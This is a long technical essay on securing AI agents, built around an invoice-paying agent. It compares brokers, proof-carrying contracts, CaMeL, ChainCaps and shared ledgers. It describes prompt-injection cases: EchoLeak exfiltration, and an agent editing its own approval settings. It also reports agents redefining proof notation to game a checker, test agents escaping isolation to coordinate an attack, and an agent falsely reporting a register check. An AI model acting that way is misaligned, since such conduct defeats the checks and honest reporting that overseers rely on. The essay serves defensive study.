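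Suppose the invoice agent has a budget of 5,000 euros for October and has already committed 4,600. The bank may charge a fee of up to 15 euros per payment. A payment of 390 euros could bring the total to 5,005, so no valid proof exists. A payment of 380 euros would bring it to at most 4,995, so the agent can prove that the total will stay within budget.

The agent doesn't need a separate limit for each payment. In an example by Ciliberto and colleagues, the hotel budget for a three-night trip is 2,000 euros. A limit of 600 euros per night would keep spending within the budget, but it would also reject one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total 1,900.

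### What the model must include

If the author of the model forgot the bank's fee, the agent could correctly prove that a payment of 390 euros is within the budget, and the company could still overspend. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore assume *coverage*: the model must include every state that can occur during a call, whoever causes it. For the invoice agent, this could include:

- payments that finance staff make from the same account, up to an agreed limit
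- fees that grow with time, up to a known rate
- every answer that the bank may give, including an error or no answer
- a supplier's price offer that expires, or an order that the supplier cancels.

A broad model is safer but can prevent useful work. If the model includes staff withdrawals of any amount at any time, the agent can never prove that the account will stay above zero, so it cannot make any payments under that constraint.

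Coverage concerns the states that the tools report. Two more assumptions connect these to the world. *Fidelity* means that the recorded state remains a true description while the tools run. *Adequacy* means that the constraints on the record are enough to protect what the parties care about:

```
record s describes world w, and s satisfies C   ⇒   w is safe
```

Fidelity can depend on whether the Airlock records a payment order before or after sending it. The Airlock adds each order to a register first, because the bank may charge the account before its reply arrives. The entry stays even if the reply never comes. The register can therefore overstate spending but cannot understate it, provided the bank never charges more than an order allows. If the Airlock waited for the reply before making the entry, one lost reply could leave a real payment out of the budget.

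The agent must also be isolated, able to act only through the Airlock. Otherwise the model of every tool would have to include anything the agent might do on its own while the tool runs. A hostile agent might break the contract in that time, so no call could pass. With isolation, engineers can analyse each tool once and rely on the result for every agent. This argument gives a formal reason for complete mediation.

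The world can also change while the agent is working on its proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs control steps in which it waits, corrects the state or ends the contract. A proof must cover every state that could result from a stated number of these steps, whereas He and Yu's broker checks the target's state once, before it acts. The control steps also let the Airlock enforce a deadline. It can begin a refund in time without the agent's help, though it cannot guarantee that the bank completes the transfer.

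Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints protect the world at every instant until the contract closes, provided that these assumptions hold, the proof checker is sound, and the Airlock works correctly. The proof covers one agent under one contract.

A sound checker is useless if it checks the wrong statement. Proof languages let users define their own notation, so an agent could redefine the symbols in a difficult statement to make the statement mean only "true". Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited such changes in a system for submitting proofs. The Airlock must therefore form the statement itself from the agreed definitions.

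No proof can establish that the parties wrote down what they wanted. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but fail to require matching dates. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet evaluated whether agents find proofs quickly enough for practical use, or how much work it takes to write a contract.

### Five guarantees compared

A machine-checked proof, such as those in *Agenra*, rules out mistakes in the reasoning but doesn't show that its assumptions are true. For each guarantee, the table therefore lists both the kind of support and the trusted components.

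| System | Guarantee | Against whom | Trusted components | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Execution Broker (He and Yu) | No protected change without a valid, unused and matching permit | Any agent without credentials of its own | Broker, signing keys, revocation service, ledger, target's access control | Proof sketch; tests |
| Authenticated Workflows (Rajagopalan and Rao) | Every operation that runs has a valid signature and satisfies the policy | Attackers who control applications, content, the network or some components' keys | Cryptography, key registry, policy store, checking code | Short written proofs; tests |
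| *Kairos* | No effect leaves before the monitor releases it | A fully hostile agent | Host, virtual machine, monitor, model provider | Short argument from definitions; the attack tests concern authorization, which has no guarantee |
| *Agenra* | No permission exceeds its quota, and each approval allows at most one call | An agent that deliberately proposes forbidden calls | Python code, tool declarations, content scanners, Lean compiler and runtime | Machine-checked proofs of the core; tests |
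| Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | The agreed protection holds in the world until the contract closes | Any isolated agent | Proof checker, Airlock, tool models, outside services, wording of the contract | Machine-checked proofs, according to the paper; no evaluation in practical use |

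## Harm done within the permission granted

The per-agent guarantee rules out only payments without a valid permit, so it allows any payment that has one, including payments the company would never have wanted.

### Three actions that pass every check

The paper merchant's 480-euro invoice for paper it never delivered passes every check unless the policy requires confirmation of delivery. Mao and colleagues describe a "delegated" level of autonomy, at which an agent acts alone within its policy and people review its work periodically. At that level, the company may not notice the loss until somebody compares payments with deliveries.

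A correct payment can also disclose private data. Suppose the company owes 390 euros to S-120, an office furniture supplier, for a special chair. The agent pays the right amount to the right account but writes "chair for A. Novak, back injury" in the invoice field, which the bank forwards as the payment reference. The finance manager's token allows any text in that field. The supplier and both banks now have information about an employee's health. The company could restrict the field to digits, but it can't do that for tools such as email, which need free text.

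In another deployment, an agent maintains the company's servers and may delete test databases more than 30 days old. It deletes one that is 45 days old and holds the only copy of a colleague's measurements. The permit contains the exact name of the database, and the broker deletes only that database.

In all these cases, the broker compares an action with a permission, and the action fits. It does not compare the action with what the principal meant. With *P* for the permitted actions and *W* for the actions that the principal would want if they knew all the facts:

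```
the broker ensures:    a ∈ P
harm it cannot detect: a ∈ P  and  a ∉ W
```

The company writes *P* in advance, in terms the broker can check, such as a supplier, an amount or an age in days. *W* depends on facts outside the request, such as whether the paper arrived. Tightening *P* helps only until it excludes useful work. For example, a limit of 400 euros would have stopped the false invoice, but it would also have stopped every honest invoice for 480 euros.

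### Injection, error and intent

A broker can receive the same request from an agent that follows a stranger's instruction, one that has made a mistake, or one that faithfully serves a dishonest principal, though the remedies for these cases differ.

An outsider can steer an agent with an injected instruction, and the agent then acts on its own valid authority, like Hardy's confused deputy. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot published in 2025, worked this way. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes how an email led the assistant to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's software fetched the image, the request sent the data to the attacker. The assistant was allowed to include images, and the address used a permitted domain, so the data left through a parameter of an allowed action, as in the chair example. Copilot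 reportedly now removes embedded images from incoming external content.

Another flaw from 2025, which the National Vulnerability Database lists as CVE-2025-53773, let an agent use a permitted action to disable the checks on it. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked the user before running commands but could write project files without asking, including the file with the setting that controlled the approval prompts. A comment in a source file could therefore make the agent switch off the prompts and then run a command. Dongol notes that later versions of the editor ask the user before the agent edits such settings. Letting the invoice agent edit the approved-supplier list would be a similar mistake.

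A model can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. If it reads 48.00 as 480.00, the payment is still below the limit. A correct call can also reach the wrong place. Kim and Kang had a model request a task list from an empty OpenClaw session. In all three runs, the same call went to a different session after a reconnection, and that session contained a task. The call only read a list, but a deletion that reached the wrong session could destroy someone else's work.

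A malicious principal is the hardest of these cases for a broker, because the harmful policy is genuine. A finance manager could add their own company to the approved list and sign a token for invoices of up to 500 euros. The agent would then pay that company's false invoices as instructed. Requiring a second person to sign changes to the list would help against one dishonest employee. If the business owner wants to use the agent to defraud others, no rule the owner controls will prevent it. The bank or another service can still refuse, and the signed policy may later serve as evidence of whose key authorised the payments.

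### CaMeL separates the request from the data

The strongest technical defence against injected instructions is *information-flow control*, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what it may influence. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied it to agents in 2025 with CaMeL, one of the defences that *Kairos* tested.

CaMeL uses two language models, or two separate copies of one. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a complete program for the task. For "pay the latest invoice from S-114", the program might look like this:

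```
mail    = read_latest_invoice(sender="S-114")
details = quarantined_model("Give the amount and invoice number", mail)
pay(supplier="S-114", amount=details.amount, invoice=details.number)
```

An interpreter, the program that carries out these lines, then fetches the mail. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads it and returns the two values. A hidden instruction to pay a stranger can corrupt these values, but it cannot add a second `pay` call, because the privileged model finished the program before the quarantined model read the mail. This property is called *control-flow integrity*, and it means that the agent takes only the steps that the privileged model wrote in response to the trusted request.

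The interpreter also attaches labels to values. According to *SPA* (2026), which presents a related design, CaMeL's labels record where data originated and which principals may receive it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are not the signed tokens that a broker checks. When a value is computed from other values, the interpreter records that it depends on all of them. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny it with a reason.

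For the chair, the labels might be:

| Value | Origin | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier S-120 | The finance manager's request | The bank and S-120 |
| 390 euros | The invoice from S-120 | The bank and S-120 |
| "back injury" | A personnel file | The personnel department |

A policy for `pay` could allow a call only if the bank and the supplier are both permitted to receive every value in it. It would then refuse a call containing the reference text, whether an attack or a model error put it there. Labels can therefore also prevent some accidental disclosures.

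A similar check can protect an agent that doesn't follow a fixed program. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the company first registers who owns each sensitive record and who may receive it. A separate component inspects the destination and content of every outgoing call. A summary of two records still needs permission for both. If the system can't determine whether a recipient is trustworthy, a language model outside the agent's main loop decides, based only on the relevant records and the proposed text. This again relies on a model's judgment, though the attacker's original message doesn't reach that model directly.

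### What CaMeL prevented in tests

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure in these tests than filtering the available tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, and completed only modestly fewer tasks. The later tests in *Kairos* found CaMeL just as secure, but with a much larger drop in tasks completed, to well under half.

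Differences in how well the tools are documented may explain some of this spread. An ordinary agent can infer the structure of a tool's output from the output itself, but CaMeL's planner needs that structure in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output to get reasonable results, and the original tests had also included such descriptions.

Their own experiment divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under one coordinating agent, and ran 949 attacks per model and configuration. It set no policies on data, so it tested only the separation of program and data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

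| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because participants in a large public competition who adapted their attacks to the target succeeded against every frontier model tested. The few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL all exploited the same gap. One agent put untrusted text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

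On a second set of tasks, from industrial maintenance, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner wrote the whole program before the data arrived. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool's output shows it is needed, but CaMeL can take only the steps that the planner foresaw. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, which the program then used. A maintenance agent that deletes files could make the same mistake without any attacker.

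Results on newer attack cases are less favourable. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used a recent model, so no attacks succeeded on a selection of existing cases, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, but CaMeL's utility was only 27.5 percent. PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5 percent of attacks and had a utility of 90 percent. These figures are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

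AgentDojo's scores can also understate an agent's utility under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the injected text replaces the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack.

### Comparing the agent with one that cannot be injected

These tests count attacks from a predefined list. A general definition of a successful injection is harder to find. The classical integrity rule is that untrusted input must not influence trusted output, but the invoice agent breaks this rule whenever it pays the amount printed on an invoice.

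Dongol instead compares the agent with a *reference agent*. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted text only as data, never as instructions. The real agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can make it do only what an attacker could also make the reference do. The definition uses two records of a run *r*. *T*(*r*) lists its trusted inputs, and *TE*(*r*) lists its trusted inputs and effects together, in the order they occurred.

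```
for all completed runs r1, r2 of the real agent:
   T(r1) = T(r2)  and  TE(r1) ≠ TE(r2)
      ⇒  the reference has runs q1, q2, from corresponding
          starting states, with
          TE(q1) = TE(r1)  and  TE(q2) = TE(r2)
```

If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different records, something else caused the difference, normally the attacker's text. The reference must then also be able to produce each record, though it may read a different invoice to do so.

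Dongol's example is the task "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email". The agent in the example obeys every instruction in the email.

| Content of the email | Effect | Could the reference do this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Pays Bob | Yes | Accepted |
| An instruction to make Mallory the payee | Pays Mallory | Yes, if an invoice named Mallory as payee | Accepted |
| An instruction to pay Mallory 1,000 pounds as well | Pays twice | No, its plan has one payment | Rejected |
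| An instruction to delete the email afterwards | Pays and deletes | No, its plan has no deletion | Rejected |

Accepting the payment to Mallory is reasonable because the injected instruction achieved nothing for the attacker that an ordinary false invoice would not have. The weakness is in the plan, which trusts any payee on an invoice. The company can correct the plan, for example by allowing only approved payees, and check the correction on the reference. If the real agent has relative integrity, the rule then also holds in every run where an attacker could change the outcome.

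The order of events also matters. Suppose the user cancels the task after the payment. If an attacker delays the payment until after the cancellation, the trusted inputs and the set of effects stay the same, but *TE* changes. A reference that respects the cancellation cannot reproduce that order, so the delay counts as an attack under the definition.

EchoLeak passes this test, because an honest email could contain an image address that already included the same data. It fails a separate confidentiality test, *relative security*, which allows only leaks that the reference could also cause. If the user's private data changes while the attacker's email stays the same, the real agent requests a different image, but the reference still requests the same one.

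An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Dongol's example is a support desk where a language model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. One deceptive email makes the model accept it for any customer. The reference also confirms correct credentials and sends order details to customers who supply them, so there is a matching run for each test. But no single email could obtain two customers' details from the reference. The stronger property of *relative robustness* requires the same reference runs to match both the leak and the effects, which this support desk fails. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes the problem.

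The definition also helps compare defences. If the monitor withdraws the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the agent passes all three tests but can no longer pay legitimate bills. A list of approved payees blocks payments to strangers, but an injection can still cause a second payment to a supplier on the list. Dongol checked the proofs for these agents by machine. The proofs apply to simplified models and assume a plan fixed before the agent read any untrusted content.

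A false invoice for 480 euros passes because the reference would pay it too. The definition also assumes that the user's inputs and the plan are trustworthy, so it does not cover a dishonest finance manager or a plan that always pays the wrong supplier.

### What untrusted text can still choose

In the CaMeL program for the paper merchant, the amount and invoice number come from the merchant's mail, so the merchant can choose any amount the policy allows. If the program contains a condition, the merchant may also influence which branch the agent takes. Suppose the plan is to pay urgent invoices immediately and send the others to the manager. If the merchant falsely marks an invoice as urgent, the agent pays it without the manager's review, even though the agent takes only planned steps.

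Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this *branch steering*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and different page layouts. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance that frontier models reach without the separation. They also note that CaMeL and similar designs don't suit tasks whose steps come from an untrusted document, such as an installation guide.

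*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tests these attacks on a benchmark of 101 tasks. On the tasks that suited all the agents, attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against one that separated planning from reading. The paper's own system, COBRA, also fixes the permitted destinations, tools and values for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a critical value comes neither from the user nor from an authorised source, COBRA prompts the user for it.

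COBRA stopped every attack and kept 97 percent of the separated agent's performance on harmless tasks. But Zingrillo and colleagues designed the benchmark around COBRA's protections, and it counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the constraints in force. A false invoice that satisfies all of them would not count. The result shows that COBRA enforces its constraints, but not how much harm an agent can do without violating them.

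Labels depend on rules in the same way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL does not check data flow when it runs without policies. With policies, according to *SPA*, its guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. For the invoice agent, a policy that refuses every amount from an untrusted source blocks all invoices, while one that accepts amounts up to 500 euros lets the agent pay the false invoice.

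The labels can also be too broad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers it an open question which parts of a model's context should have separate labels, because the model processes the whole context as one sequence of tokens. If the output receives every label in the context, it picks up restrictions from text that had no influence on it. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and estimates statistically which inputs affected a call, so that the labels of the other inputs can be removed. In its tests with agents under attack, it removed more unnecessary labels than most of the other methods tested and kept almost all the labels that mattered, but such an estimate can still drop a label that the policy needed.

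Labels can also go missing because of a simpler, known gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues report. If the program leaves a value unchanged because of untrusted text, the value can keep its trusted label. In the invoice program, a variable `needs_review` might start as true and become false only if the invoice is marked urgent. When the invoice isn't marked urgent, the variable stays true because of what the supplier wrote, but its label lists only the trusted program as its origin.

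## Harm from many permitted actions and many agents

Information-flow labels follow data through one agent's work. Several permitted actions, by one agent or by many, can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. The guarantee that no protected effect happens without a valid permit can hold for every agent without preventing this harm.

### A customer file and a mail

Suppose the company's customer service agent may read customer files, so that it can answer questions about orders, and may send email to outside addresses. If the agent reads a file and emails the contents to a stranger, the broker checks two requests and allows both. Reading the file harms nobody by itself, and an email with other content would have been harmless too.

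Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with rules that require several abilities at once. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, contains the set and everything that its members make possible together:

```
cl({read})       = {read}
cl({send})       = {send}
cl({read, send}) = {read, send, disclose}
```

If the company forbids disclosure, an agent with one of the two abilities is safe, but an agent with both is not. Two agents with one ability each are also unsafe if they can work together. Spera proves from an example of this size that checking each part separately does not guarantee that the whole is safe, and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In 900 recorded tool sequences from two public collections, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several earlier results. Such steps are therefore common,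 but they are not necessarily dangerous. A travel itinerary, for example, needs both a flight and a hotel booking. Spera has a provisional patent on the method.

Muruaga's gateway handles the customer file with a list of forbidden combinations. It records the types of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Once the agent has read a customer file, the gateway refuses all outside mail for the rest of the session. Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list covers every such outcome, the list stays the same during the session, and the gateway decides on one request at a time. Without the last condition, one sub-agent could read the file while another sends the mail, and both checks might pass before either action is recorded.

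A complete list is hard to guarantee. On 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a public set of attacks, the full list stopped every theft, but 39.9 percent succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. The list also fails if the agent reads the file in one session and sends the mail in the next. A permanent record would prevent this, but an agent that had once read a customer file could never write to a supplier again. Even with separate records for each session, the gateway's checks together lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

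### Forty payments of 450 euros

Now suppose each of the company's forty departments has its own invoice agent, with the usual limit of 500 euros per invoice. The paper merchant sends each department an invoice for 450 euros, and every agent pays. No payment breaks a limit, and the merchant receives 18,000 euros. If the company wants to spend at most 5,000 euros a month with this supplier, it has two rules:

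```
each payment:   x_i ≤ 500                       for i = 1, ..., 40
the company:    x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_40 ≤ 5,000
```

The first rule holds in all forty cases, but the total exceeds the second rule's limit by 13,000 euros. The individual limits cap the total at 40 × 500 = 20,000 euros, but this cap rises with each additional agent or invoice.

A check that receives only x_1 cannot enforce the second rule. It should allow the payment if the other 39 agents pay nothing, since the total is then 450 euros, but refuse it if they pay 17,550 euros. The check receives the same request in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The company could make the separate checks safe by lowering each limit to 125 euros, a fortieth of 5,000, but that would block every 450-euro invoice, even in a month with only one.

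The company's limit is still a safety property, because a specific payment takes the total past 5,000 euros. A monitor can therefore enforce the limit if all forty payments pass through it and it keeps a running total. He and Yu's eight conditions don't include such a total. Spera's closure can't express the problem either, because an ability in that model is either present or absent and never runs out.

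A monitor that keeps a running total of payments does not need to predict what agents will do, because it only adds up payments as they arrive. Analysing the agents beforehand cannot replace that total. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that runs programs, whether it will ever run one that behaves like a given dangerous program. Fixed bounds on memory and time make prediction possible in principle, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast enough for large cases. The paper also concludes that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

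The customer file and the forty payments need different remedies, and permitted actions can combine in three other ways.

| What combines | Example | What a check of one action lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in sequence | An agent reads a customer file, then sends a mail | The history of the data in the mail |
| Uses of a shared resource | Forty agents spend one budget | The total so far |
| Messages between agents | One agent reads the file and passes the text to another, which mails it | The origin of the text |
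| Identities of one owner | A supplier registers under four names | The owner behind the names |
| Decisions of similar agents | One false invoice deceives forty copies of a model | The number of agents making the same mistake |

### ChainCaps: permissions attached to data

If reading a customer file and sending outside mail are a forbidden pair, an agent that has read such a file can't send any outside mail, even about the weather. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the restriction to the data instead, which makes it a form of information-flow control. Each value has a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines values, the result may go only to destinations that all of them may reach.

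Suppose the agent summarises a customer file, which may appear only on the company's own screens, together with a public price list, which may go anywhere:

```
B(summary) = Pass(summarise) ∩ B(customer file) ∩ B(price list)
```

`Pass` is the largest set of destinations that the tool's description allows for its output. The summary may appear on the company's screens, but a proxy between the agent and its tools refuses to mail it. A person can release the summary with a permit for this request and this data. Jiang and colleagues prove that without such a release, data reaches a destination only if every source of that data was allowed there from the start.

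Label creep also occurs in ChainCaps. The proxy keeps one budget for the model's whole context and narrows it whenever new data enters, so after the agent has read the customer file, the proxy may block even an email about the weather. Clearing the budget between tasks lowered the rate of wrongful refusals on difficult harmless tasks from 45 to 20 percent.

In tests with five models, 56 hostile tasks and 26 harmless ones, attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 percent of cases without ChainCaps and in 0 to 4.8 percent with it. The agents still completed at least 96 percent of the harmless tasks. Jiang and colleagues chose the hostile tasks to produce unsafe combinations, so the 25 to 68 percent range doesn't describe ordinary use. Most of the attacks that still succeeded with ChainCaps used scripts and shell commands, whose effects the proxy could not fully observe.

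The proxy adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call, so speed is no obstacle. The greater burden is describing each tool's sources and destinations. In a separate test, expert descriptions stopped every attack, and descriptions written with a checklist stopped 90.9 percent. Naive descriptions stopped 27.3 percent and let only half of the harmless tasks finish. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 11 attacks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between expert and naive descriptions is large.

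ChainCaps does not help with the forty payments, because its budgets list destinations, not amounts. It also needs shared state when there are several agents. If two agents use separate proxies and one sends the other a summary, the restriction on destinations still applies only if the proxies pass it on with the text.

### One ledger for many agents

The forty payments need a shared total. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes one as part of a system that treats each agent action as an insured risk and takes it through three phases.

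1. **Quote.** The system estimates a reserve, a cautious figure for how much more loss the action could cause than a safe default. For a payment, the default might be a draft that waits for a person's approval.
2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the ledger deducts it and issues a token for this action. Otherwise the system uses the safe default or asks a person.
3. **Commit.** The program with the credentials carries out the action if the action, the rules and the relevant data still match the token.

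For the company's monthly limit, the reserve can equal the invoice amount. After ten payments of 450 euros, 500 euros remain. If two agents both read that balance and then each pay 450 euros, the total reaches 5,400 euros. Chen's ledger checks and deducts in one indivisible step, so only one of them can pay. The total stops at 4,950 euros, and the remaining 29 invoices go to a person. When a refund is split into five smaller ones, the system also charges all five to the same budget.

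This protection slows payments, because all forty agents have to wait for the same ledger, and no agent can pay while it is down. Running several copies of the ledger, so that the others can outvote a corrupt one, would slow payments much further, as Laws and colleagues measured for SAGA. The company could instead divide the budget among departments in advance. Each department could then pay without consulting the others, but one with 600 euros of legitimate invoices might have to wait while another's share went unused.

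Sharing a budget also lets one agent exhaust it for all the others. An attacker who steers a single agent into eleven useless purchases leaves too little for any other department to pay a 450-euro invoice. Chen's cautious reserves make the budget run out even sooner, because the ledger deducts the full reserve and doesn't return the difference when the actual loss is smaller.

Chen had three models propose changes to a live database, and no losses occurred at low budgets. The system refuses most risky actions when the budget is that low, so the result confirms the refusals but gives little evidence about the quality of the estimates. The design does not cover stolen credentials or hidden channels.

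### One owner with several names

A limit per supplier works only if the company can recognise the supplier. Suppose the paper merchant registers four companies and sends ten invoices from each. Each of the four receives 4,500 euros, which is below the monthly limit of 5,000, and the merchant again collects 18,000.

An operator who pays for the risk of its own agents has a similar reason to spread their actions over several accounts. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, charges each action for the increase in a function Φ of the account's total exposure *E*:

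```
charge for one action  = Φ(E after) − Φ(E before)
sum of all the charges = Φ(E at the end) − Φ(E at the start)
```

The intermediate values cancel, so within one account forty payments of 450 euros incur the same charge as a single payment of 18,000. For example, if Φ(*E*) = (*E* / 1,000)², one account with 18,000 euros incurs a charge of 18² = 324 euros, but four accounts with 4,500 euros each incur only 4 × 4.5² = 81 euros in total. Chen states that the result does not automatically extend to other sessions, other legal entities or agents acting on the operator's behalf.

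In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) therefore adds up the exposure of all accounts under common control before computing the charge, which brings the charge back to 324 euros. The proof assumes that an owner cannot avoid the count by relabelling actions, creating proxy agents or using related companies. It relies on contract terms, ownership records and audits to identify beforehand which accounts belong together.

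The company could require each agent and each supplier account to have one accountable owner. SAGA requires an outside service to confirm each user's identity, but that doesn't show whether one person owns four companies or four people act for one owner. The rule would be reliable only if many services shared ownership records.

Such records prevent people from using agents anonymously. The registry's operator could disclose only whether two accounts have the same owner, but would still know who runs which agents. The operator could also shut an owner out of every service that relies on the registry.

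### Messages between agents

In Spera's example, the abilities to read the customer file and to send mail can be split between two agents, so that neither has both. If the first agent sends the file's text to the second as an ordinary work message, the second can mail it out. A broker that checks the mail's recipient has no record of where the text came from.

Agents can also cause damage without passing on any secret. Suppose a stock agent reorders paper whenever supplies run low, and a cash agent cancels large orders whenever the account balance falls below a threshold. Each cancellation costs a fee, which lowers the balance further and makes the next cancellation more likely. Every order and cancellation has a permit, but the company keeps paying fees and never receives any paper.

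*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) addresses such loops by having each agent negotiate with the agents its work directly depends on. Their agreement remains a proposal until a separate authority approves it under a signed policy, because the agents might agree on something forbidden, or an attacker might control one of them. The stock and cash agents could agree on a smaller order this way. Negotiation takes time, though, and covers only the dependencies that somebody has identified.

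In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents communicated by leaving messages in a shared store for software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

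Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed this. The incident is less useful as evidence about brokers, because Wijk and colleagues do not describe a broker of the kind discussed here and the attack itself went beyond the agents' assigned tasks. Only the use of the package store resembles harm through permitted actions. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

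Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A company can remove unnecessary shared stores and record what agents write to the ones it keeps. But agents that work together need a way to communicate, and a person or program that reads all their messages also reads the customer data in them.

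### Similar agents that fail together

Many of the agents in the July incident started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. This gave them a common objective before they exchanged any messages.

Invoice agents can fail together. Suppose each of a company's forty invoice agents has a 1 percent chance of paying a false invoice for 450 euros. The expected loss is 40 × 0.01 × 450 = 180 euros, whether or not their mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agents pay is less than one in a billion. If all forty run the same model with the same instructions, an invoice that deceives one may deceive them all. In that case, the company has a 1 percent chance of losing 18,000 euros. Testing agents one at a time cannot distinguish these situations, because each agent's error rate is 1 percent in both.

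Using different models helps only if their errors differ, as with the validators that vote on proposals. The shared ledger is more dependable here because it stops the payments before their total exceeds 5,000 euros, whatever caused the mistakes.

Chen's more general guarantee partly allows for related errors. Each reserve may be too low with a small probability, as long as these probabilities add up to no more than a fixed allowance. If an allowance of 1 percent is split equally among forty reserves, each may be too low with a probability of 0.025 percent. The sum is a valid upper limit on the probability that any reserve is too low, even when the failures coincide. But each estimate must be that reliable, and if the same faulty method produces all forty, the guarantee can fail for all of them at once.

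### Rules between companies

Suppose instead that the forty agents belong to forty companies, and a fraudster sends each company one invoice for paper that never arrives. Each company loses 450 euros, and the fraudster gains 18,000. Each company sees only one payment, which is within its limits, so it can't detect the pattern from its own records. The fraudster's bank could detect it, and so could the companies if they compared invoices.

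*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers according to the rules that the agents share. Where one organisation governs all the agents, it can decide alone to impose a control such as a shared ledger. Where several organisations have agreed on rules for a shared environment, none can impose a control on the others, and their interests may conflict. In open environments there is no central authority, and controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action. The framework identifies who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

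A marketplace for office supplies would belong to the middle tier. Its members could agree that every supplier must disclose its owner, that a new supplier may receive at most 5,000 euros a month in total from all members, and that members must report false invoices within a day. The payment limit would stop the fraud after eleven payments. To enforce it, the marketplace needs a record of who paid each new supplier and how much, and competitors would also want that information. Members could instead report only suspicious invoices, which would reveal less, but all forty members might pay before the first report arrives.

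The ledger's operator would also gain power over the whole market. It could delay a supplier's payments or block them by mistake, and an honest new supplier with more than 5,000 euros of orders would need its permission to grow. Splitting the ledger among several operators would reduce each one's power, but a fraudster could then collect up to 5,000 euros through each operator unless the operators shared their totals.

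## Harm that involves no action the broker checks

A shared ledger can stop a fraud because each false invoice leads to a payment the ledger can count. But an agent can also cause harm without requesting a payment. Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent whether a new stationery supplier is reliable. The agent says it found the company in the trade register, though it never looked there. The manager adds the supplier to the approved list and signs the change. When the supplier sends false invoices, they pass every check and the broker pays them.

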